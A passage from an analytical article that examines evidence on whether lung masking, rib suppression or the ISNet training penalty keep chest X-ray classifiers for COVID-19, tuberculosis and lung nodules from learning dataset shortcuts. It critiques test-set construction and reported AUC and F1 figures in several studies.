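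Seven false positives for COVID-19 in 1,665 images is also suspiciously few. In the Cochrane review, X-ray readers wrongly flagged 27% of people without COVID-19. The ISNet was much worse at recognising healthy lungs, and classified 157 of the 370 normal images as pneumonia. This is medically odd, because telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia should be harder than telling pneumonia from a healthy chest.

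The external test set may explain this. It has 370 normal and 1,295 pneumonia images. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* had earlier used the same number of healthy adults from Montgomery and Shenzhen and the same number of pneumonia images from NIH. The COVID-19 images for training came from the Brixia collection in Italy, and the only other COVID-19 collection in the study is the Spanish BIMCV-COVID-19+. The external test images for each diagnosis therefore probably came from a different place, as in training. If the Italian and Spanish images had something in common inside the lungs, such as similar sharpness, the ISNet could have used it in both, because its penalty applies only to the background.

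The tuberculosis result is better evidence because Montgomery and Shenzhen each supplied both infected and healthy patients for the external test. The scores were less impressive, but the ISNet did clearly better than masking. Compared with the plain network, it scored slightly lower on the internal test (an F1 of 0.974 versus more than 0.985) but much higher on the external one.

### The best case for preprocessing

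Preprocessing has practical advantages. Horry and colleagues point out that disentanglement requires researchers to know in advance what the network should ignore. They were interested in federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model without sharing their images, and thought it would involve too many different sources for disentanglement alone. This difficulty already arises in COVIDx, where the single label "Cohen" covers images from many hospitals and publications. Unlike a training penalty, masking also guarantees that lettering outside the lungs can't affect the diagnosis. Teixeira and colleagues argued on similar grounds that segmentation makes a model more reliable even when it doesn't raise the score.

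The external results also give masking some support. In the ISNet study, masking raised the average F1 score for the COVID-19 task by 0.10, and the 95% ranges for the plain and masked networks did not overlap. Masking also raised the AUC for tuberculosis by 0.09 on a test where both labels came from the same hospitals.

In the smaller comparison in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, the network with masking classified seven more of the 150 images correctly than the one without, and its AUC was 0.917 compared with 0.906. It recognised eight more pneumonia images and four more COVID-19 images, but five fewer normal ones. An earlier study by other researchers found that masking lowered accuracy by about 1% on an internal test. Bassi and Attux, who ran the 150-image comparison, suggest that the results differ because the tests were different.

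Horry and colleagues made the strongest claim for preprocessing, though for lung nodules rather than COVID-19. They trained a VGG16 on the JSRT collection, which has 154 images with a nodule and 93 without. They equalized the contrast of every image and tried different combinations of masking, cropping and rib suppression, in which a neural network fades out the bones.

Some nodules were extremely hard to see. After each round of training, the researchers removed the nodule image that the models had misclassified most often, until the two classes were the same size. These are the internal AUCs before and after that pruning:

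| Steps added to equalization | All images | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 0.935 |
| Rib suppression | 0.704 | 0.926 |
| Masking | 0.726 | 0.881 |
| Masking and rib suppression | 0.749 | 0.903 |
| Masking and cropping | 0.707 | 0.910 |
| All three | 0.742 | 0.905 |

Masking alone made the internal results worse only after pruning. On the full collection, it raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.726. The researchers nevertheless report that masking worsened the internal results, and they take this as strong evidence that it had removed a shortcut. The scores after pruning are also inflated, because the researchers removed the hardest nodules from the test data too. For comparison, twenty radiologists averaged 0.833 on the original collection.

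Horry and colleagues ran the external test on X-rays of lung cancer patients from another collection, LIDC. With equalization alone, the model did not generalize at all, and adding only masking made the results worse. The model with all three extra steps classified 89% of the images correctly. The researchers conclude that differences in how clearly the ribs show up had interfered with classification, and that masking helps only after rib suppression has dealt with those differences.

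But LIDC contains no X-rays of people without cancer, so the 89% is the share of nodule images that the model found. A model that labeled every image as containing a nodule would have reached 100%. Rib suppression and cropping may have made nodules easier to recognise, or they may have raised the model's scores for every unfamiliar image. Testing the same model on healthy chests from the LIDC hospitals would have distinguished between these explanations.
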